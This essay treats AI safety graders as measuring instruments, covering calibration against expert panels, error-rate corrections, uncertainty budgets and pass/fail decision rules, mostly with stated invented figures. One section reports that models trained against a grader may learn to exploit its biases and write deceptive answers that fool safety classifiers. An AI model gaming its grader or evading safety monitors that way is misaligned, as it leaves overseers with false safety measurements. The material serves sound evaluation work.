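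The laboratory's harm grader can't return a tie, but the laboratory can still test it with blanks. These are responses that contain no harmful help, such as plain refusals and answers about baking bread, so every flag on them is false. The laboratory needs to mix the blanks with responses that the panel has labelled harmful, for the same reason that Usami and colleagues needed unequal pairs.

### Comparing with experts, group by group

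The comparison with reference labels measures the errors that matter most, and it has to go below the overall average. Suppose the laboratory's 300 labelled responses split evenly between chemical and cyber requests (the counts are invented):

| | Harmful, according to the panel | Of these, flagged | Harmless, according to the panel | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12 | 11 | 138 | 4 |
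| Cyber | 12 | 7 | 138 | 14 |
| Both | 24 | 18 | 276 | 18 |

The grader flags 36 of the 300 responses (12%), while the panel found harm in 8%. The panel's labels show that the two kinds of request are equally likely to produce harmful help, but the grader flags more cyber responses (21 against 15). The gap in false flags is unlikely to be chance. The gap in missed cases (five for cyber, one for the other kind) easily could be, because there are only 12 harmful responses of each kind. To learn more about missed cases, the laboratory would have to label more harmful responses, which are scarce.

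Real graders show such differences between groups. Usami and colleagues ran a larger test of 485 questions on a version of Qwen3.5-35B, which met both requirements overall with both prompts. But with the strict prompt, it picked the better answer only 37.7% of the time on questions that test whether an answer follows precise instructions. Zhu also found that errors were concentrated, with 25 of the grader's 85 errors on five of the 130 checklist lines. Maintainers of such a checklist can start by rewriting those five lines.

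OpenAI published two rubric-based benchmarks in 2025 and checked the grader for each against human judgements. HealthBench scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. Its grader, GPT-4.1, reached an F1 score of about 0.71 against physicians' judgements of whether answers met a subset of those criteria. F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives found, and HealthBench averages it over "met" and "not met". OpenAI scored individual physicians the same way, and the grader did better than the average physician in most themes. PaperBench tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. OpenAI tested its graders on replication attempts that people had already marked, and the best one, built on o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83. However, F1 doesn't measure whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient.

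*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five ways of building a grader on four sets of expert-graded material: school essays, long biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and HarmBench's labelled responses. The simplest method, one call with the original rubric, was usually the most accurate. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 with that method had a mean absolute error of 9.8% of the scale. When a model rewrote the rubric to be clearer and more structured, the error rose to 43.6%. Automatic prompt optimisation raised it to 46.9%, possibly because the optimiser had tuned the prompt to synthetic examples.

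Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-expert graders, who cost about 1,500 times more. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Each set had only three non-expert graders, and the AI models tested are now old. Like F1, mean absolute error ignores the direction of errors, so it doesn't separate a steady bias from scatter that would average out.

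To correct its 12% figure, the laboratory needs to know the direction of the grader's errors, so it should record false flags and missed cases separately for each group.

### When the sample can influence the grader

A magnetic powder can change a balance's reading by pulling on its metal parts, but nobody selected the powder because it gave a favourable reading. An AI model may have gone through something close to that selection, because developers often use AI graders during training and adjust the model towards responses that score well. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained this way may learn to exploit the grader's biases instead of giving better answers. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards a response that the grader wrongly approves as much as one that deserves approval.

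Suppose a grader catches 90% of a model's harmful responses. The developer trains the model against that grader, and the flag rate falls from 11% to 2%. Experts then read the new responses and find harm in 6% (all figures are invented). Training made the model safer, but the grader now catches at most a third of the harmful responses. The grader's configuration has not changed, and repeating the calibration on the old reference set would still give 90%. Training against a different grader could also lower this grader's catch rate if the two graders make similar mistakes.

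The influence can also raise the count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which concludes that AI graders do not reliably measure how well models resist attacks, describes earlier work on models that write deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers. Other studies it reviews found that graders put completeness, politeness and formatting ahead of correctness or safety. The paper distinguishes three ways the material can differ from what a grader was validated on: a new attack, a new model or a new set of requests. A safety test often involves all three at once, and the paper criticizes earlier research for not examining their combined effect.

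A laboratory has to recheck its harm grader for every model it assesses, even one that writes in a familiar style. The panel should label a fresh random sample of that model's responses, including unflagged ones, because those will contain the harmful responses of a model that has learned to avoid flags. The laboratory should also ask the developer which graders were used in training, and keep its own prompt and rubric private until the test is over. If the flag rate drops sharply between two versions of a model but the panel's labels show no similar drop, the laboratory should trust the panel.

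## Correcting a score for the grader's known errors

A laboratory can't correct a flag rate by subtracting a fixed amount, the way the technician subtracted 0.0030 g from her balance's reading. False flags raise the rate and missed cases lower it, and the net effect depends on what share of the responses are harmful.

The 300 labelled responses included only 24 harmful ones, too few to measure sensitivity well. Suppose the laboratory assembles a larger calibration set, partly from earlier assessments of other models, in which the panel labels 200 responses harmful and 300 harmless. The grader flags 180 of the harmful responses and 15 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.

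### From flag rate to harm rate

Let θ be the true share of harmful responses and p the share that the grader flags. The flags consist of harmful responses that it catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the laboratory it gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. To check this, suppose about 82 of the 1,000 responses are harmful. The grader catches 74 of them and wrongly flags 46 of the other 918, which makes 120 flags, or 12%. More than a third of the flags are false, but the formula can't identify which ones.

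The denominator is Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the grader does better than guessing. When J is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies small errors in the numerator.

The formula can give a negative rate. If the grader had flagged only 3% of the responses, the corrected rate would be −2.4%, because false flags alone should have produced 5%. Either chance played a part or the grader has a lower false-flag rate on these responses than on the calibration set, so the laboratory should check the specificity before it reports zero.

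The error rates must also be measured per the same unit as the flag rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders that check AI agents handling transactions, illustrates the correction with a sensitivity of about 0.2, measured per type of fault, and a flag rate measured per turn of conversation. Because of this mismatch, the paper presents its result as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

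### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

The corrected rate inherits chance variation from the 1,000 graded responses and from both parts of the calibration set. With n graded responses, m₀ harmless calibration items and m₁ harmful ones, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

| Source | Contribution to the standard error |
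|---|---|
| 1,000 graded responses | 1.2 points |
| Specificity, from 300 harmless items | 1.4 points |
| Sensitivity, from 200 harmful items | 0.2 points |
| Combined, as the root of the sum of squares | 1.8 points |

The 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 11.8%. Specificity matters most because over 90% of the responses are harmless. Grading a million responses instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error only to 1.4 points. If the laboratory is making a claim only about its 1,000 saved responses, not about how the model would respond to further requests, the standard error is about 1.6 points.

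*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether items from different reviewers were similar in 65,704 pairs. Its error rates came from only 164 labelled pairs. It classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones correctly. The paper's intervals allow for the small calibration set and for the resemblance between pairs from the same reviewed paper. A safety laboratory also needs to allow for resemblance if many of its requests are variants of one another.

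*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., ICML 2026) recommends an interval that works better in small samples. The method adds one correct and one wrong verdict to each calibration group, adds about two flags and two non-flags to the test data, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. The laboratory's interval becomes 4.4% to 11.7%. In simulations with 1,000 test items, 200 calibration items, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was, while intervals around the raw flag rate almost never did.

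Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two groups, after a small pilot sample to estimate the error rates:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

Under the rule, the laboratory would use about 419 harmless items and 81 harmful ones instead of 300 and 200, which would reduce the standard error from 1.8 to 1.7 points.

Correcting a score removes bias but adds noise, and sometimes the noise outweighs the benefit. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers, then checked how often an AI grader recovered the exact human ranking. With Gemini 3 Flash as grader, correction raised exact recovery from 0% to 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, a better grader, correction lowered it from 86% to 46% when 10% of the data was used for calibration, but raised it from 61% to 75% when 40% was.

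The laboratory may not need the grader at all. If the panel labelled 500 random responses from the model, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the grader plus 500 calibration labels. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a grader beats human labels alone. A grader with these error rates meets it only if the true rate is between about 8% and 87% and the grader scores a practically unlimited number of responses. None of the seven graders they tested met the condition on the chatbot comparisons, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

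Graders save expert time when one calibration set is used for many assessments. At the earlier rate, labelling 500 responses would take three experts 250 hours, which is too much work to repeat for each new model. But a reused calibration is valid only if the grader's error rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that assumption by using fresh labels to measure the grader's average error on a random sample of the responses being assessed. If the laboratory chose its original 300 responses at random from the 1,000, it proceeds as follows.

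1. It runs the grader on the 700 unlabelled responses, and the grader flags 84, or 12%.
2. It compares the grader with the panel on the 300 labelled ones. The grader flags 36 and the panel finds 24 harmful, so the grader overstates the rate by 12 in 300, or 4 points.
3. It subtracts the 4 points from the 12% and reports 8%.

The method needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It doesn't matter why the grader errs or on which responses, as long as the sample is random.

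A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

estimate = panel's rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the grader out. The best λ minimises the variance, and is about 0.33 here. All four methods below give 8.0% because the invented flag rates are equal in the two parts, but they differ in precision.

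| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 2.9 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.0 points |
| Panel's labels alone | 1.6 points |
| PPI++ | 1.4 points |

The plain method does worse than ignoring the grader, because harm is uncommon and the grader makes as many errors as there are harmful responses. With PPI++, using the grader helps about as much as adding 90 labels.

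In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that when the labels are a random sample of the assessed outputs, even plain prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula, unless the grader is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the formula. By the textbook calculation, those 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so these weak graders added little or nothing.

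Prediction-powered inference fails when the labels are not a random sample. In the enriched set of 200 harmful and 300 harmless responses, the grader flags 195, or 39%, compared with the panel's 40%. Adding that one-point difference to 12% gives 13%, well above the 8.2% from the formula. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the formula stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets differ in their share of positive cases, while the alternatives they compared do not. Their simulations kept the grader's error rates constant.

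### When the error rates change

Suppose the grader's specificity on the new model's responses is 0.90, not 0.95, perhaps because the model discusses dangerous topics in more detail without helping anyone cause harm. If the other figures hold, the same 12% flag rate gives a corrected harmful rate of 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%. That is below the interval of 4.6% to 11.8%, which accounts for chance variation in the calibration set but not for differences between the calibration responses and the new model's. At a specificity of 0.88, all 120 flags could be false.

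Sensitivity affects the corrected rate less. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.70, the corrected rate would rise from 8.2% to 10.8%. It could fall much further for a model that a developer had trained against a similar grader.

Error rates also differ between topics, as they did for the chemical and cyber requests. The panel found a rate of 8% in both topics, but the grader flagged 10% of chemical requests and 14% of cyber requests. Correcting both flag rates with the pooled error rates gives 5.1% for chemical and 10.9% for cyber. This widens the gap from 4 percentage points to 5.8 and makes cyber requests look about twice as risky. Using each topic's own error rates gives 8.0% for both.

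Rewording the prompt can have the same effect even when overall accuracy barely changes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy was 96.6% with the base prompt and 96.0% with the longest one. The share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, so overly strict errors roughly tripled. An evaluator who kept the old calibration after such a change would correct too much for leniency and too little for strictness.

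### Comparing two models with one calibration

Developers are most tempted to reuse a calibration when they want to know whether a new version is safer than the old one. If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, the raw difference in scores has the right sign but is only J times the true difference, so dividing by J corrects it.

If the error rates differ, division makes the comparison worse. Suppose that 8% of both versions' responses are harmful, so the true gap is zero. The grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both versions, but its specificity is 0.95 for the old one and 0.92 for the new one. The grader flags 11.8% of the old responses and 14.6% of the new ones, a raw gap of 2.8 points. Correcting both rates with the old calibration increases the gap to 3.2 points.

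*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on AI agents that fix software bugs, using 20 pairs of agent versions and 250 tasks. Three graders read the proposed fixes, and the projects' own tests supplied the reference result. The difference between versions, estimated from the graders' raw verdicts, was off by 3.8 points. Correcting it with the graders' error rates on the old version raised the error to 19.5 points. The graders also accepted failed fixes more often when more capable agents wrote them.

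Errors in the reference may explain part of that last pattern. The tasks are from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found many tests that reject working solutions. A more capable agent probably writes more fixes that work but fail such tests, and a grader is right to accept them. Nobody has yet reviewed the fixes by hand to check this.

In a more extreme case, Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice biology questions with an answer key. Mistral Large graded each model's reasoning without seeing its final answer, and the calibration shared by both models came only from Qwen's responses.

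| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, with Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, with each model's own calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model, and the shared calibration more than doubled the error. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the formula treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong. Separate calibrations removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use, because J for Gemma was only 0.09; even PPI++ overshot.

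Some of this disagreement between the grader and the key may come from a difference in definition. The grader had to decide whether the reasoning was sound enough to reach the right answer, whereas the key recorded only whether the answer was right. If a model picked the right option after weak reasoning, a grader that rejected the response as instructed would be counted as missing a correct case. Correction formulas can't distinguish these cases from real grader errors.

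### Whether a bias that depends on content is an instrument error

An ordinary balance also has an error that depends on the sample. Air supports a bulky object more than a compact one of the same mass, so a balance calibrated with steel weights shows about 1 g too little for a kilogram of water. When this matters, technicians correct for it using the sample's density. An error that depends on the sample may therefore still be correctable. Lee and colleagues propose an equivalent correction for AI graders: estimate the error rates separately for, say, short and long responses, correct each group's score, and then average the results.

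The analogy is limited. Physics explains why density is the only property of the sample that affects buoyancy, but nobody has a comparable theory of what influences a language model's grading. An evaluator can group responses by length, topic and tone and still miss the feature that affects the grader's errors. In Li's study of customer-service agents, one grader reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the reference score ignored. Few evaluators would have thought to calibrate for that habit in advance. Each extra group also needs its own harmful examples, and the panel has few.

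A laboratory has good reason to correct a score when the transcript shows the feature that the error depends on, the grader has been calibrated over that feature's whole range, and there is no sign that the model was trained to exploit it. Length and language often meet these conditions. If the grader errs because a response hides its harm well, the laboratory can't measure that feature without already knowing whether the response is harmful, so it should label a fresh random sample instead.

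### Evidence that a correction transfers

The natural test is to label some of the new model's responses and check whether the grader's error rates match the old ones. A difference that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence of a match. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in Mistral Large's J between Qwen and Gemma, yet the shared calibration put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead.

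The laboratory should instead decide beforehand how large a change it can tolerate, then show that the real change is smaller. In the running example, a one-point change in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.1 points. To measure specificity on the new model to within 2 points, the panel would have to label about 460 harmless responses. With that many labels from the new model, the laboratory could estimate the harm rate directly and wouldn't need the old calibration.

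Testing transfer one model at a time therefore saves no effort. A better approach is to correct each previously assessed model's flag rate with a calibration built from the others, then compare the result with the panel's labels. If the errors are small across many models, including ones from different developers, the laboratory has grounds to expect a small error on the next. If specificity typically varies between models by 2 points, the laboratory can include that variation in its standard error, which rises from 1.8 to 2.8 points. The interval for the harm rate then widens to between 2.7% and 13.8%.

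## Drawing up an uncertainty budget and deciding against a threshold

The corrected harm rate of 8.2% has a standard error of 1.8 points, which covers only chance variation in the graded responses and the calibration labels. A different prompt or a different reading of "harmful" would also have changed the result. Laboratories list all these sources of uncertainty in an uncertainty budget, a table that gives the size of each and shows how they combine. The method comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM.

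1. Write a measurement model, an equation that gives the result in terms of everything that could noticeably affect it.
2. List the inputs to that equation and estimate each one.
3. Give each input a standard uncertainty, either from repeated observations (Type A) or from other evidence (Type B).
4. Multiply each uncertainty by the amount the result changes when that input changes by one unit, and combine these contributions as variances. If some inputs tend to err together, add terms for that too.
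5. Multiply the combined figure by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, to get the expanded uncertainty, and state the factor.

JCGM gives the example of a technician measuring a voltage with a digital voltmeter. Her repeated readings average 0.928571 V, with a standard uncertainty of 12 µV. According to the manufacturer, the instrument's own error is at most 15 µV either way. She adds a correction for this error to her model, with a best estimate of zero. Because she treats every value within the limits as equally likely, the correction has a standard uncertainty of 15/√3, or 8.7 µV. It doesn't change the result, but it raises the combined standard uncertainty to about 15 µV.

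### A budget for the harm rate

The testing laboratory adds two such corrections to the formula for the corrected rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + W + D

W is the effect of the prompt's wording and D the effect of how people read "harmful". Both have a best estimate of zero.

To estimate W, the laboratory writes five prompts that express the same rubric. It corrects each prompt's flag rate with that prompt's own error rates, and the five corrected rates have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. With so few prompts, this standard deviation is uncertain by about 35%, according to a formula in the GUM. The laboratory estimates D by judgement. Its fixed definition still leaves "serious injury" open to interpretation, and it estimates that reasonable readings could move the rate by up to 2.6 points either way. Dividing by √3 gives 1.5 points.

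| Source | Type | Standard uncertainty of the input, in points | Change in the result per point | Contribution, in points | Variance, in units of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sampled responses | A | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| Specificity, from 300 labels | A | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.85 |
| Sensitivity, from 200 labels | A | 2.12 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Prompt wording | A | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
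| Readings of "harmful" | B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Combined | | | | 2.6 | 6.60 |

A variance of 0.0001 is one percentage point squared, so the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of 6.60, or 2.6 points. A coverage factor of 2 gives an expanded uncertainty of 5.1 points, and the laboratory reports 8.2% ± 5.1%.

The budget also shows where further effort would pay off. The table below assumes half an hour of expert time per label, as before.

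| Change | Extra expert time | Combined standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.6 points |
| Grade 10,000 responses instead of 1,000 | None | 2.3 points |
| Label 300 more harmless responses | 150 hours | 2.4 points |
| Label 200 more harmful responses | At least 100 hours | 2.6 points |
| Average the results of four prompt wordings | None | 2.4 points |
| Define "serious", cutting that line to 0.5 points | A few meetings | 2.1 points |

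Clarifying the definition is the best use of effort and needs no new labels. Labelling more harmful responses would be a waste here, unless the aim is to detect rare failures. Using several prompts takes only more computing time, because the same labels can calibrate all of them.

### Assumptions that a grader strains

JCGM assumes that a measurement can be modelled mathematically as closely as the required accuracy demands. Electrical theory provides such a model for a voltmeter, but no theory explains why one prompt produces more flags than another. W therefore only describes the scatter the laboratory observed across five prompts, and a sixth might fall well outside it.

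The GUM also treats the measurand as having essentially one value. "Harmful help" still has several defensible values at the accuracy the laboratory wants, so the largest item in the laboratory's uncertainty budget comes from the definition.

Another assumption is that the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic effect it knows about, so that the remaining error averages zero. This may not hold when a calibration is reused on a new model.

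Finally, the sampling line is calculated as if the 1,000 responses were independent. Suppose they came from 100 requests, each reworded ten times, and that responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the flag rate would then be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The sampling line would rise from 1.46 to about 4.1, and the combined uncertainty from 2.6 to 3.0 points.

### Variance across items, runs and graders

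To find out how much each source matters, an evaluator can repeat parts of the measurement and split the variance among the sources. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) does this with generalised linear mixed models. In these, the log odds that a language model answers a question correctly depend on its ability and the question's difficulty. They are called "mixed" because they treat the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions.

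Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalised accuracy (performance on all similar questions). Evaluators often calculate the standard error as the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that on GPQA-Diamond this formula makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide, because the questions are fixed and add no sampling uncertainty.

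The same formula is valid for generalised accuracy, but running each question several times narrows the interval. The mixed model narrows it further but requires more assumptions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so an evaluator who doesn't specify which accuracy she means could report either a significant difference or none.

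The mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the tested models were more consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. Researchers at Princeton University similarly argue that a developer can work on the tasks an AI agent always fails, but has no obvious place to start if the agent fails different tasks each time.

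Because the three benchmarks have answer keys, Keller and colleagues didn't need a term for the grader. A safety laboratory does. Suppose the variance of a single yes-or-no verdict is 0.080 between responses and 0.026 between repeated verdicts on the same response, and that prompt wordings shift the whole flag rate with a standard deviation of one point. Leaving aside interactions between prompts and responses, the uncertainty of the raw flag rate depends on the design (all figures are invented):

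| Design | Verdicts | Variance from responses | From repeats | From prompts | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 responses, one prompt, one run | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 responses, one prompt, five runs | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.4 points |
| 5,000 responses, one prompt, one run | 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 responses, five prompts, one run each | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.0 points |

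The variances are again in units of 0.0001. Running the same prompt five times is the easiest option, but it barely reduces the variance. Using five different prompts takes the same number of verdicts and reduces the variance most, because no other option in the table reduces the variance between prompts. The same reasoning applies to using several grader models.

An evaluator who can run each prompt only a few times could look at *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which treats prompt templates as test items and estimates how much performance varies between them. In a test of the underlying method, estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses generalizability theory to split benchmark scores into shares due to architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment, but it does not include a share for graders.

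### Passing or failing a limit

Suppose the developer has promised to release its model only if no more than 10% of responses to risky requests give harmful help. The measured rate is 8.2%, but the expanded interval runs from 3.1% to 13.4%. Calibration laboratories often face this situation. *Words and concepts in Metrology*, from RISE, Sweden's national metrology institute, describes a thermometer that must read correctly to within 1.0 °C. It reads 0.6 °C too high, with an uncertainty of 0.5 °C, so its true error could exceed the limit.

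A decision rule sets out in advance how to account for uncertainty when declaring a pass or a fail. Clause 7.8.6 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that makes such a declaration to document its decision rule, take account of the risk of a wrong decision, and apply the rule. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) adds that the laboratory and its customer should agree on the rule before measurement begins, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

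The simplest rule, simple acceptance, passes any measured value within the limit. A value exactly on the limit then has a 50% chance of being a wrong pass. To reduce that risk, a laboratory can set a stricter limit for the measured value. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a republication of the JCGM's guide 106 by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, sets out the mathematics. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the probability that the true rate meets the limit is

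Φ((limit − measured rate) / standard uncertainty)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the laboratory this is Φ(1.8 / 2.6), or about 75%, so a pass would have a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

| Rule | Highest measured rate that passes | Result for 8.2% | Greatest chance that a pass is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 10% | Pass | 50% |
| At most a 5% chance of a wrong pass | 5.8% | Fail | 5% |
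| Guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty | 4.9% | Fail | 2.3% |

Even if the laboratory made all five improvements in the earlier table, the result of 8.2% would not pass under the strictest rule. The combined uncertainty would fall to 1.3 points and the acceptance limit would rise to only 7.5%, so the developer would have to make the model safer to pass.

UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, explains in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) that even simple acceptance is valid only with a cap on the uncertainty. It calls a conformity decision that ignores uncertainty altogether "worthless", and an accredited laboratory can't issue one even if the customer asks. OIML gives an example from the verification of measuring instruments, where the expanded uncertainty may be at most a third of the permitted error. If the laboratory and its customer adopted that ratio,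 the cap would be 3.3 points, and a measurement with an uncertainty of 5.1 points could not support a pass at all.

A laboratory can also use more than two outcomes. In ILAC's four-way scheme, a result inside the guard band, such as this one, is a "conditional pass". If the customer does not want a verdict, the laboratory just reports 8.2% ± 5.1%.

These rules apply to rates. If a decision depends on the label of one response, UKAS suggests reporting how reliable the examiner is. In its example, an inspector classifies the fading of a textile as "moderate", and the report gives the inspector's false-classification rate in a proficiency test, which is below 0.5%. The harm grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, more than ten times the inspector's rate, so a person should review any single flag before anyone acts on it.

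### Who should bear the risk

Guard bands can also work in the other direction, as when police need strong evidence that a driver broke the speed limit before they issue a ticket. OIML calculates that police who want to be 99.9% sure, using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%, should issue a ticket in a 100 km/h zone only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more. With a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty, a regulator who had to prove that the developer had broken its promise would need a measured rate above 15.1%, and a developer who had to prove that it had kept the promise would need a rate below 4.9%. Between those figures neither could prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof would lose.

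OIML calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In its example, 90 of every 100 resistors a factory makes meet the specification. With a narrow guard band, inspectors reject seven of the good ones and accept one of the bad ones. With a wider band, they would reject more bad resistors but also more good ones.

ILAC holds that the recipient of a statement of conformity takes the risk because the recipient chooses the decision rule. That is reasonable when a factory buys a thermometer calibration. But a developer may use the laboratory's result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. As the laboratory's customer, the developer can choose simple acceptance, even though a wrong pass mostly harms people who had no say in the choice. A regulator or another body that doesn't profit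 from the release would be better placed to set the rule, and there is a good case for a guard band when the harm could be severe.

Under the strictest rule, a model with a true rate of 5% would fail about half the time, even though its rate is only half the limit. The developer might then delay a useful product or spend months fixing a problem the model doesn't have. Paying for a better measurement could reduce that risk, since each percentage point cut from the standard uncertainty raises the acceptance limit by two points.

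When the guard band depends on a laboratory's own uncertainty, a laboratory can also pass more models by overlooking sources of uncertainty. If the laboratory left out prompt wording and interpretations of "harmful", its expanded uncertainty would fall to 3.7 points and it could pass models measured at up to 6.3%. Developers would then have a reason to hire the laboratory that counted the fewest sources. ILAC describes how the World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by setting the same guard band for every laboratory, usually from their combined results in comparison rounds. AI testing has no such rounds yet, so a regulator would initially have to set the band by judgement.

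### Errors missing from the budget

A tidy budget may inspire too much trust because it includes only the errors that somebody thought of. According to JCGM, an unrecognised systematic effect contributes to the error but can't be included in the uncertainty, and the uncertainty isn't meant to cover blunders in recording or analysing data. A parser that counts unreadable verdicts as safe is one such blunder.

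The laboratory's own budget omits how much the grader's specificity varies between models. A typical variation of 2 points would add a variance of about 4.7, twice the largest variance in the table. Including it would raise the combined uncertainty to 3.4 points and lower the strictest acceptance limit to 3.3%. The conflicting determinations of the Planck constant in 2017 suggest that such gaps occur even in physics.

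JCGM advises metrologists to revise a measurement model when independent measurements of the same quantity differ by more than the model predicts. The laboratory can make this check because its panel labelled 300 randomly chosen responses and found harm in 8.0%, close to the corrected estimate of 8.2%. But both figures have wide uncertainties, so the comparison would reliably reveal an error missing from the model only if it exceeded about four or five percentage points. It also can't reveal a mistake that the panel and the grader share.

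Doubling the total uncertainty is a poor precaution because readers could no longer tell which part of it rests on evidence. A wider guard band, stated in the report, gives similar protection and still lets readers check the budget. The report should also list the conditions under which the budget holds. For example, suppose the developer had trained the model against a similar grader, and the laboratory's grader caught only a third of the harmful responses instead of 90%. The same 120 flags would then imply a harm rate of about 25%, far outside the stated interval.

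## Finding the rarest failure the grader can detect

A safety case may depend on a failure much rarer than the harm in the laboratory's budget. Suppose the developer asks whether its model ever gives complete, working instructions for a weapon that could kill many people. The laboratory collects 100,000 transcripts and runs the grader on them with a rubric for this failure. The grader again catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts (all figures in this example are invented).

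If the model fails once in 10,000 transcripts, the set contains ten failures. The grader flags nine of them, along with about 5,000 harmless transcripts, so only about one flag in 560 marks a real failure. Doctors who screen healthy people for a rare disease have the same problem. Before anyone reads the flagged transcripts, the laboratory needs to know how common a failure must be for the number of flags alone to reveal it.

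### What a blank reads

Analytical chemists ask this about traces of a substance. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* describes how Lloyd Currie settled the question in 1968. Currie applied eight definitions of "detection limit" from the literature to one radioactivity measurement and got answers that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. He replaced them with separate terms, two of which matter here:

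- The critical level is the reading above which a chemist may conclude that the substance is present. It is set so that a blank exceeds it only 5% of the time.
- The detection limit is the true amount that will produce a reading above the critical level 95% of the time.

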